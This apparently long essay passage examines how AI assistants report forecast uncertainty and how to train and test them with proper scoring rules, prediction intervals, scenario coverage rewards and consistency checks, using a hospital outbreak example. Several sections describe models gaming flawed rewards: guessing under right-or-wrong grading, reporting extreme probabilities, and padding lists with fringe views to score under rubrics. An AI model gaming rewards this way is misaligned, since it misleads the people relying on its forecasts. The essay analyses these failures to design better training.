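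Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that everyone in such debates relies on probabilities, and that stating them makes people accountable. In mid-December 2021 the crowd on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, while some commentators wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't. The crowd's forecast was 45% in late January and reached 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could follow the change and can now check it, whereas a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" fits almost any outcome. This is only one success, though, and a critic could find failures.

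Numbers also let people find inconsistencies before anything happens, which a word like "negligible" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack carried out with AI, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate.

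The reply about accountability is strong for forecasts of outbreaks and invasions, which can soon be checked, but much weaker for forecasts about the year 2100. People could be judged on their short-run forecasts in the meantime, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on those was almost uncorrelated with views on the long-run risk. The remaining case for stating numbers is that others can then criticise the reasoning, which doesn't require a government to act on the exact value.

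Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk. The hospital applied the same test when it checked whether every forecast fell on one side of its threshold. This test also requires numbers, since somebody has to say how far the range extends, so the two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. They disagree most about policies that are worthwhile only if the high estimates are right. For those policies, a minister should expect more from an assistant than a hospital does, because the hospital is spending its own money, while the minister may impose burdens on people who reject the estimate. The minister needs to be able to show those people whose judgement it was and why others differ.

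### A layered answer for the hospital

An assistant can avoid both false precision and evasive breadth by giving its best estimate first and then the information that a reader needs in order to question it. For the hospital, that might be:

> I estimate about 12%, but experts' estimates run from 3% to 25%, mainly because of the new strain, and that range is wide enough to change your decision. I give the strain roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving and getting past existing immunity. At your costs, buying makes sense above 10%, so I would buy, though it's close. If you put the strain's chance below about one in eight, keeping the money makes more sense.

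By giving the first number, the assistant commits to a view that somebody can later score. That number has to be a real estimate, and the later figures have to agree with it. If the chance of an outbreak is 25% when the strain takes hold and 8% when it doesn't, an overall forecast of 12% implies about a 24% chance that the strain takes hold. An assistant that gave that forecast and then said the strain was "very unlikely" to take hold would contradict itself, and a reader could catch it.

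The range shows how much the estimate could defensibly vary, so it should include only analyses the assistant would be willing to defend as reasonable.

Naming the cause of the disagreement takes more work, because the most obvious dispute may not be the only one that matters. The advice above assumes that the surveillance team's 8% is right for a year without the new strain. If the historical team's 3% is the better guide to such a year, the overall chance is 3% + 22% × q, where q is the chance that the strain takes hold. If q is 24%, the overall chance is about 8%, and the hospital should not buy. Buying would make sense only if q were above about 32%. So two people who agree about the strain could still disagree about the purchase. A manager in a hurry doesn't need this detail, but the assistant should have checked for it and should mention it to anyone who asks how solid the advice is.

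The last layer links the forecast to the decision, and it often makes the others unnecessary. If the stockpile cost $3 million, the assistant could say, "I wouldn't buy at this price. Even the most worrying analysis gives a 25% chance, and buying makes sense only above 30%."

Managers given a layered forecast may still remember the 12% and forget the rest, so the warning about disagreement belongs in the first sentence. Sometimes the assistant will have no basis for one of the layers. If it knows nothing useful about whether the strain will arrive, it shouldn't invent a one-in-four chance. It can say that it has no good estimate and that the hospital should buy if its own virologist puts the chance of arrival above about 12%, or above 32% if the historical record is the better guide to ordinary years.

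## How each way of reporting can be trained

The best estimate in the layered answer, "about 12%", is much easier to train than the rest because the developer can see at the end of the year whether the hospital had an outbreak and grade the number. No later event will show whether 3% to 25% was the right range, or whether the assistant described the right experts.

Developers usually train a model to report forecasts by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely in future. The model gets better at whatever the reward measures, so the developer needs a reward that is highest for an honest forecast.

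### Why the Brier score favours honest forecasts

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p and the model reports q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if there is an outbreak and q² if there isn't, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The expected penalty therefore has only one minimum, at the honest forecast, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. In training, the reward is the negative of the penalty.

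A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a model that believed the probability was 12% would expect a penalty of 0.211 for reporting 12% and only 0.12 for reporting 0%. It would learn to report 0% or 100% every time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards that are not proper, one of them based on an absolute difference, and says they don't necessarily encourage calibration.

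Even with a proper score, a wrong forecast can score better than the correct one on any single question. If the correct probability of an outbreak is 12%, a forecast of 3% scores better in the 88 years out of 100 that have no outbreak. The 12% forecast scores better on average only because 3% scores so badly in the other 12 years. Developers therefore need thousands of questions with known outcomes.

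### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The standard reward for models that reason before answering is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives no more for admitting ignorance than for a mistake. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess.

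This reward also trains the model not to express uncertainty. The expected reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option (*SanSi*, 2026). A model asked whether the hospital will have an outbreak would learn to answer "no" with complete confidence, though it would be right only 88% of the time.

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state its confidence q alongside its answer, and to subtract a Brier penalty:

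reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.19 by giving that answer and stating 50% confidence. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

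Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy was about the same with right-or-wrong grading (63.0%) and with the Brier penalty (62.1%), but calibration error was 0.37 without the penalty and 0.03 with it. On six other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training raised the original model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the penalty cut it to 0.21.

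An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. A separate model trained only to judge the first model's answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the others. The new reward's practical advantage is that one model can both answer the questions and judge its answers.

### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Forecasting questions suit this method because their answers eventually become known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related headlines. The model matched or beat o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, and its probabilities became much better calibrated.

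*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) extended the approach to about 50,000 questions, many of them open-ended, such as who will win an election. For the open-ended questions, adding a bonus for correct answers worked better than using the Brier score alone, which barely rewarded the model for finding the right answer when its confidence was low. With the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. Yes-or-no questions like the hospital's don't need the bonus, and the researchers used only the Brier score for them.

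Any strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy, but models trained on different ones don't turn out the same. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model on 7,076 resolved news questions with each of five proper scores and tested it on another 965. Two of the five come from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most:

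| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Most weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The fifth, the spherical score, gave results similar to those of the Brier reward. About 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier reward more than doubled the model's improvement over that score, from 0.018 to 0.039.

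The score that emphasises low probabilities is a natural choice for buyers like the hospital because its weight peaks at 12.5%, close to the hospital's threshold. It did slightly worse than the Brier reward on the overall Brier score, but that average is a poor measure of decisions near 10%. The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so the small differences between the top rows may be due to chance.

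These models were given their evidence, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained their model to search for it. The model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, could search only the news available by each date, and received a Brier reward for every forecast. They show that a forecaster's shortfall from the best possible score has two parts, one from the evidence it failed to find and one from errors in turning the evidence it found into probabilities. By giving one model the evidence that another had gathered, they found that training had improved both the search and the use of evidence.

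On one benchmark, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These figures are much higher than those in the table because many of the benchmark's questions have more than two possible outcomes and the score adds up the errors on all of them. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the original model's 0.731.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper score. The most common one, GRPO, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for a group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model's forecasts for the hospital vary slightly around the correct 12%. In years with an outbreak, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier penalty about seven times as much as in years without one. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so outbreaks affect training much less than they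 should. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would pull the forecast toward about 1.8%, and the hospital would not buy.

The fix is to leave out the division, as both Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues found that keeping it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the fault.

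A model may also have seen the answers before it is trained to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining text. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events after their model's release. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that goes further and trains on questions that are still open, giving the reward once the answer is known. That works for questions that resolve within days, but a developer would have to wait up to a year for the answer to the hospital's question.

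The survey also calls for comparing this training with recalibrating a model's forecasts afterwards, using equal data and computing power. Recalibration can correct a consistent bias, but it can't teach a model to find better evidence, so there is a stronger case that Ye and colleagues' method is worth the resources it uses.

### Why the same method fails for a range

A developer might try to grade a range by applying the Brier score to whichever end is closer to the outcome. In Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, this is the starting point. The upper end counts if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. An obvious correction is to add the width of the range as a further penalty. The table shows both versions:

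| Report | Closer end, outbreak | Closer end, no outbreak | With width added, outbreak | With width added, no outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.7744 | 0.0144 | 0.7744 | 0.0144 |
| 3% to 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0009 | 0.7825 | 0.2209 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the width penalty, a range of 0% to 100% is never penalized, so a model would learn to give that range for every question. With the penalty, the single forecast of 12% scores better than the range of 3% to 25% whether or not there is an outbreak, so the model would learn never to give that range. A lighter penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the developer adds only a tenth of the width, a report of 5% to 25% still scores better than 3% to 25% in both cases, so a forecaster who considers 3% defensible would do better to leave it out.

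Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous score that is a single real number is strictly proper for ranges. A range has two ends that can vary separately, so the possible ranges fill an area. Each range also has two penalties, one for each outcome. To stop one range from beating another under both outcomes, any change that lowers one penalty must raise the other, so all the pairs of penalties must lie along a curve. A continuous formula can't map an area onto a curve without giving some different ranges the same pair of penalties. The forecaster then has no reason to report the true range instead of another with identical penalties.

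James Joyce holds both that beliefs should be judged by their accuracy and that thin evidence calls for a range. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to show that these two claims conflict if accuracy is a single number that changes smoothly and rational people, judging by accuracy, must consider only their own beliefs reasonable. Giving up smoothness would not help much, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere.

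They would relax the last requirement, so that people need only count their own beliefs among the reasonable ones. But they prove that any plausible score would then give a range the same result as some single number inside it. If that number were the midpoint, 3% to 25% would always score the same as 14%, and 0% to 100% the same as 50%. They accept this because they think the quality of the evidence, rather than accuracy, justifies using ranges. Others, including the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, take the theorem as a reason to reject ranges. Training an AI assistant on such a score would not teach it how wide to make its ranges.

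### Two scores instead of one

Joyce's own response is to deny that one number can measure a range's accuracy, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show how two numbers could. They use one score for each end. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with a reported range from x to y, the penalties are:

| Score | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | (1 − x)² | 1 + x² |
| Upper end | 1 + (1 − y)² | y² |

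The forecaster's report doesn't change the added 1s, but they determine which probability is the worst case. If the forecaster follows maximin, they judge each report by its worst expected penalty. On the lower score, the expected penalty is 1 − 2px + x², which is highest when p is lowest. If the forecaster's range is 3% to 25%, the worst case is 3%, and the best report is x = 3%. On the upper score, the expected penalty is highest when p is highest, so the best report is y = 25%.

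Adding the two scores together would bring the problem back. A completely ignorant forecaster who honestly reports 0% to 100% would always get a total penalty of 2, but could get 1.5 by reporting 50%. The scores must stay separate, and the second should only break ties on the first, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. Seidenfeld and colleagues call this a lexicographic score and prove that it is strictly proper for a forecaster who applies maximin, either alone or after E-admissibility.

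*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) sets a weaker requirement for the score. A range implies which bets are worth taking, so Konek counts two kinds of error: accepting bets that lose and failing to accept bets that win. Konek aims to find, for any consistent set of beliefs, a score on which no rival set does better in every case. Someone still has to choose the score, and that choice determines how much each kind of error matters.

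### Choosing the decision rule after the forecast

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) traces the problem to the forecaster's indecision. Someone who takes both 3% and 25% seriously may find that one report has the better expected score if the probability is 3% and another if it is 25%, and have no basis for deciding which matters more. The paper's solution involves the person who will use the forecast.

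In the simplest version, the hospital tells the forecaster how it will combine the probabilities in the range, for example by giving the two ends equal weight. The hospital acts on the report and pays the forecaster a share of its results. The forecaster can then rank all the possible reports by applying the same weights to its own range. But it doesn't need to reveal that range, because with equal weights a report of 3% to 25% leads the hospital to act on 14%, as does a report of 14% alone. Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of payment is not strictly proper under any fixed combining rule that respects unanimity, meaning that the rule ranks one action above another whenever the first is better under every probability in the range.

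So the hospital announces only how likely it is to use each possible weighting, then draws one at random after receiving the report. The forecaster has to send a report that does well under all of them. The table shows three equally likely draws for a forecaster whose true range is 3% to 25%. For simplicity, it uses the Brier score in place of the hospital's results. The last column gives the average expected penalty in excess of the honest report's.

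| Report | All weight on the low end | Equal weights | All weight on the high end | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 25% | 3% | 14% | 25% | 0 |
| 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0.008 |
| 0% to 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.231 |

This method penalizes both a false single number and an evasively wide range. Singh and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper if every weighting has some chance of being drawn and the user's decision is sensitive enough. It avoids the impossibility theorem because the score depends on the draw as well as the report and the outcome.

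The hospital's own decision isn't sensitive enough to distinguish some ranges, because it has only two options. With a range of 3% to 25%, the hospital buys whenever the weight on the low end is below about 68%. A range of 6.5% to 17.5% leads to the same decision at every weight, so the forecaster would earn the same for either report. The hospital would need a choice with more options, such as how large a stockpile to buy, where the best amount is different for each probability.

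### What this would demand of a chat assistant

If the method were applied literally, the hospital would have to describe its stakes, say how likely it is to be cautious or bold, choose between them at random after reading the answer, and report back a year later. Few boards would let a random draw set their level of caution, and most people who ask a chat assistant a question never return to say what happened.

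A developer could do all this during training instead. A program could simulate users with many different stakes, draw a weighting after each answer, and score the result on questions that have already resolved. Real users would then benefit without taking part.

A deeper problem affects both this method and the two-part score. They assume a forecaster who already holds several probabilities and judges a report either by its expected score under the least favourable one or by the announced weights. Reinforcement learning instead favours the reports that scored best on average, and the training questions have only one set of outcomes. If 12% of cases like the hospital's ended in an outbreak, the report with the best average score under every weighting is 12%. Training would gradually move both ends of the range to 12%, leaving a single forecast.

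To keep the range from narrowing to a single number, the developer would have to score it against several sets of records. One might contain ordinary years and another only years when a new strain arrived, with the random weights deciding how much each counts. If outbreaks occurred in 3% of the first and 25% of the second, the best report would again be 3% to 25%. The width would show how much the forecast depends on which record is the better guide, which is close to what the hospital wants to know. It would also depend on which records the developer thought to include. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, so for now a developer who wants ranges has to rely mainly on prompting or on disagreement among models.

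### Prediction intervals can be trained

None of these obstacles apply to a prediction interval, because the outcome is a quantity that falls inside or outside it. A developer can train each end as a quantile, which is a value that the outcome should fall below a stated share of the time. For a quantile at level t, such as 5% or 95%, a report z and an outcome x, the penalty is

t × (x − z) if x is above z, and (1 − t) × (z − x) if it is below

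Increasing z slightly lowers the penalty by t per unit when the outcome is above z and raises it by 1 − t per unit when the outcome is below. These effects cancel on average when the chance of an outcome below z is t, so reporting the quantile honestly gives the lowest expected penalty.

The interval score combines the penalties for the two ends. It equals the width of the interval plus a multiple of the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the multiple is 20. Suppose the assistant predicts 40 to 300 outbreak patients. If the outcome is 200, the penalty is the width, 260. If the outcome is 350, the penalty is 260 + 20 × 50 = 1,260. Raising the top by one patient always adds 1 to the penalty and subtracts 20 if the outcome is higher, so it lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a higher outcome exceeds 5%.

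Konek describes a group of researchers who used such scores to combine modelling teams' forecasts of US COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths. At first, the group averaged all the eligible models. By November 2021, it was combining the ten with the best interval scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving more weight to the better ones.

A related score, the continuous ranked probability score, grades a whole distribution. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a language model to predict how much a change to a program would speed it up, using eight ordered categories. The Brier score treats every wrong category alike, while the continuous ranked probability score gives partial credit for probability placed near the correct one. Partial credit also suits patient numbers, since a forecast of 190 patients is nearly right if 200 arrive.

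A trained interval would tell the hospital how many patients to prepare for, but not that three teams disagree.

### Vaguer answers with a guaranteed error rate

Developers can also train a model to give less specific answers when it is unsure. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. They start with the most common answer, add similar ones in stages, and have a second model write a claim that covers the set at each stage. Asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model wrongly said Kyiv. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine" was still wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it true.

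The next step is to set how vague the answers should be. The method uses a separate set of questions with known answers to find a level at which the rate of false claims stays, with high statistical confidence, below a limit the developer chose in advance. The model could still always be right by saying almost nothing, the same problem that ruins the favourable-end score for ranges, but the developer can limit this by stopping at the most specific level that meets the limit. In tests, answers became steadily less informative as they became more accurate. On a hard set of factual questions, an eight-billion-parameter model could make fewer false claims than the much larger GPT-4o by being less specific.

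Asking every question 100 times takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues used about 3,800 of the resulting examples to train a model to do the rewriting directly. The trained model was better than the untrained one at following instructions about how certain to be.

This could give the hospital a range for the number of patients or the month when an outbreak begins, but not for a probability, because it works only for quantities that somebody can later check. The guarantee is also an average over questions like those used to set the level, and an outbreak of a new strain may be unlike all of them.

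### Rewards for covering several views

A good scenario set covers the main defensible views, and a developer can reward this coverage directly if a list of acceptable answers exists. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. Their model read a short description of a patient and gave three different diagnoses, each with a confidence. Its reward was the number of its diagnoses that appeared on the accepted list, minus the average Brier penalty for the confidences.

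The model trained to list diagnoses averaged 0.77 correct ones per patient. A model trained with a similar reward to give one diagnosis averaged 0.65 when asked three times, because it often repeated itself. But the list model's first diagnosis was correct for only 43% of patients, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On a set of general questions with missing information, the list model's first answer was slightly better than the single-answer model's, so the loss isn't inevitable. Still, a developer who trains an assistant to list alternatives should check that its best estimate hasn't become less accurate.

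The number of answers also has to be fixed. Under Puri and colleagues' formula, a wrong extra diagnosis with 0% confidence adds no penalty, so it lowers the average penalty per diagnosis. A model that could choose the length of its list would therefore score better by padding it with nonsense. Fixing the length at three prevents that, but if the hospital's experts held only two defensible positions, the model would still have to invent a third.

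There is no accepted list of defensible views on the hospital's outbreak, so the developer would need a way to judge answers. One option is a rubric, a checklist that another model uses to award points. It might give a point for each of the three analyses, and more points for stating the assumption behind each and the evidence that would change its holders' minds. Another option is a preference reward, where people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which they will choose.

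A rubric that only awards points encourages padding. If an additional position has even a 10% chance of matching an item on the checklist and can't lose points, including it raises the expected score. The assistant would learn to add the fourth team with the poor analysis, or someone who thinks the new strain is a hoax, in case the grader counts it. The hospital would then get a longer list in which the three serious analyses are harder to find, and a range widened by views no epidemiologist would defend.

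The developer could deduct points for positions that aren't on the checklist. If a match earns 1 point and a miss loses 0.2, adding a position raises the expected score only when its chance of matching is above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. This discourages fringe views, but also sound minority views that the checklist's writers had never heard of. The size of the deduction determines how unusual a view can be before the assistant leaves it out, so the developer should choose that size deliberately and publish it.

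Preference rewards have similar faults that are harder to see. Raters who know little about epidemiology can't tell whether a list is complete, so they may reward length, an even tone or the inclusion of their own opinion. Preference training is safer when a checkable criterion determines which answer is better. Jiang and colleagues also trained their rewriting model on preferences, but they always preferred the version whose level of vagueness their calibration data supported.

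Developers can rely less on judges by splitting a scenario set into forecasts that can be scored against what happens. The chance that the new strain arrives and escapes immunity is one forecast, and the chance of an outbreak if it does is another. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe the standard way to score a conditional forecast like the second, which is to apply the Brier score when the condition holds and give no score when it doesn't. The 25% would then be scored only in cases where a strain had arrived and escaped immunity.

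A developer can also check what experts believe. It could survey epidemiologists on hundreds of questions, ask the assistant to predict their lowest, middle and highest estimates, and score those predictions numerically against the survey results. Each end of the range would then have a right answer. But this would train the assistant to report what experts say, including their shared mistakes.

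## How to test whether an assistant reports uncertainty well

A developer can test an assistant with the same scores used in training, as long as the test questions are new to it. For single forecasts, the tester collects a long list of resolved questions and checks Brier scores and calibration, as ForecastBench does. A pass shows that the assistant's numbers were reliable on questions of that kind. If events to which an assistant gives a 12% chance happen 8% of the time, a difference that would reverse the hospital's decision, a tester needs about 470 such events to have an 80% chance of noticing.

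### Do 90% intervals contain the answer 90% of the time?

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. A program wrote the questions from news about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles from before that period, and their training data also ended before it, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

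Every model was overconfident. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 90% intervals that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, gave intervals that contained it 61.5% of the time. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because a model with sound 90% intervals would almost always score between 88% and 92% on 1,000 questions. These models are no longer the newest, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors.

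Coverage was worst for large quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the correct answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. A model could therefore reach 90% coverage overall with intervals that are too wide for small numbers and too narrow for large ones, so testers should check coverage separately by size and subject. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt specified a 90% interval and 68.2% when it specified no level, so a hospital that asks for "a likely range" may get a narrower one than it expects.

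A model could pass a coverage test by giving very wide intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. They applied it to logarithms so that questions with answers in the billions don't outweigh those with answers in the dozens. For an interval of 40 to 300 patients, the penalty for width is ln(300/40), or 2.0, and an outcome of 350 adds 20 × ln(350/300), or 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still missed 32% of the answers.

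A test should also count outcomes above and below the forecast interval separately, especially for epidemics. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models unlabeled data from the first 12 weeks of measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models did better on forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and forecast quality) but worse on forecasts sixteen weeks ahead (−0.42). They had recognized the fast growth and raised their upper estimates to match, but in most seasons the outbreak peaked well below those estimates. A Brier score at a single threshold didn't reveal the problem.

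The effect was weaker when the models were told that the numbers tracked a communicable disease, and it didn't appear for influenza, which grows less explosively. These models also did little reasoning before they answered, though in a similar experiment the models that reasoned more showed a stronger effect. A hospital that sizes its stockpile by the top of a 90% interval should check whether outcomes exceed the top about 5% of the time.

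### Ranges that pass too easily

One outbreak can't show whether "3% to 25%" was right, but a large group of events can. Höltgen counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If an assistant gives each of 200 events a range of 3% to 25%, between 6 and 50 of them should happen:

| Range given to all 200 events | Number that should happen | If 20 happen | If 60 happen |
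|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 25% | 6 to 50 | Pass | Fail |
| 8% to 12% | 16 to 24 | Pass | Fail |
| 0% to 100% | 0 to 200 | Pass | Pass |

Sixty outbreaks are weaker evidence against the assistant than they seem, because if each event had a 25% chance and they were independent, 60 or more would happen about 6% of the time. Outbreaks in the same season aren't independent, so a tester should want several seasons of results before failing an assistant. An assistant can also pass overall but fail on a particular group. If 20 of the 200 events happen but all 20 are among the 40 hospitals near an airport, the assistant fails on that group, where no more than ten outbreaks were expected. The tester should choose such groups before seeing the results, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find a failure.

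A range of 0% to 100% always contains the true rate, so the test has to judge width as well as accuracy. No single numerical score judges both properly, but a tester can check whether the assistant gives wider ranges where rates vary more. Suppose it gives 8% to 12% for bed shortages and 3% to 25% for outbreaks. Across ten regions, the rate of bed shortages should stay close to 10%, while the rate of outbreaks should vary much more. If both vary equally, the hospital learned nothing from the difference in width.

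Another test is whether people who act on the ranges do well. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) show in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that this can conflict with calibration. They assume that users follow maximin, choosing the action with the best worst-case expected result, and they treat a forecast as calibrated if users lose no more on average than it led them to expect. The single forecast that leads to the smallest losses meets this condition, but the range that leads to the smallest losses may not.

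Their example has the same 10% threshold as the hospital example. A traveller doesn't know which of two countries they are in. Getting wet costs $9, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs $1 (the amounts are scaled up here).

| | Share of days that are cloudy | Chance of rain if cloudy | Chance of rain if sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Country B | 90% | 85% | 15% |

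A forecaster who reports ranges gives an 85% to 95% chance of rain on cloudy days and 5% to 15% on sunny ones. A traveller who follows maximin then always carries an umbrella, which costs $0.59 a day in country A and less in country B. If the forecaster reports only country A's figures, the traveller makes better decisions, carrying the umbrella only on cloudy days and paying at most $0.29 a day. But those figures misstate the risk in country B, where the traveller would expect a cost of $0.09 a day and the real cost would be $0.27.

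Fröhlich and Williamson found the same tension when predicting who had a job from US census data, with states as the groups. At a 10% threshold, acting on a range built from 50 state models gave a worse result in the worst-off state than any of six single-forecast methods. But the range almost never understated the losses, while some of the single forecasts understated them badly. They also prove that widening a correct range never makes it fail their condition on losses. A tester therefore needs to measure both the loss from acting on the ranges and how far it exceeded what users were told to expect.

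### Checking scenarios against real experts

The main test of a set of scenarios is whether it accurately describes what experts think. A researcher could ask 100 epidemiologists for their estimates, then show them the hospital's three scenarios and ask which is closest to their view. If 25 choose "none of these" and most of them give the same reason, the set has missed a position. The survey would also show whether the assistant exaggerated the support for any view.

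Reviewers need to check each attributed claim against its source. If the assistant writes that a team assumed the new strain would escape immunity, a reviewer has to look for that assumption in the team's analysis. This makes invented citations easy to catch, but overstated confidence is harder to spot because the source exists and contains a similar claim. The strictest check is to ask the team whether the description matches its view.

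Two people can estimate how many positions are missing by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds six positions, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's positions, so the second person's five are probably about half of all the positions there are. That suggests a total of ten, of which the two people found eight and missed two. If both used the same search engine, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total is probably higher than ten.

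A tester can also plant documents in the material the assistant searches, such as a sound analysis in a single obscure report and a poor one that many websites repeat. The assistant should include the sound analysis and either leave out the poor one or explain what is wrong with it. An assistant that passes all these checks has shown that it can report what experts think, but the experts may be wrong.

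### What "unlikely" means to a model

Assistants often describe scenarios and ranges in words, and those words need their own tests. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions such as "possible", then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People also disagree with each other about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

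A model could interpret a word the way people do and still use it differently in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases and used them to convert models' hedges into probabilities. These probabilities often helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they worked worse than guessing. To fix this, they give each phrase a number based on how often the model is right when it uses that phrase.

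That remedy works only if the model uses the phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many new answers contradicted it. Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when it used a hedge differed from its confidence in a new sentence with the same hedge by 8 to 16 percentage points. When the new sentence came from a different set, the difference was 12 to 29 points. A hospital that has learned what an assistant means by "probably" in answers about staffing may therefore misread it in answers about epidemics.

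Words about the strength of the evidence seem even less reliable than words about likelihood. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) showed nine models, most of them small, a series of simulated forecasts. They asked the models to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but stronger phrases often didn't match higher numbers, particularly for certainty. Giving the models the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty didn't solve the problem. An assistant should therefore put numbers next to its words, and a tester should check that the two agree.

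### Questions that never resolve

Even if nobody will learn the answer to a question, a tester can check whether an assistant's forecasts are consistent with one another. The chance of an outbreak by June can't be higher than the chance by December. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. They measure each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the profit is about 0.01 on their scale, their cut-off for failure. If it gives an outbreak 1% and no outbreak 89%, the total is again ten points away from 100%, but the profit is almost six times as large. This measure is useful for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

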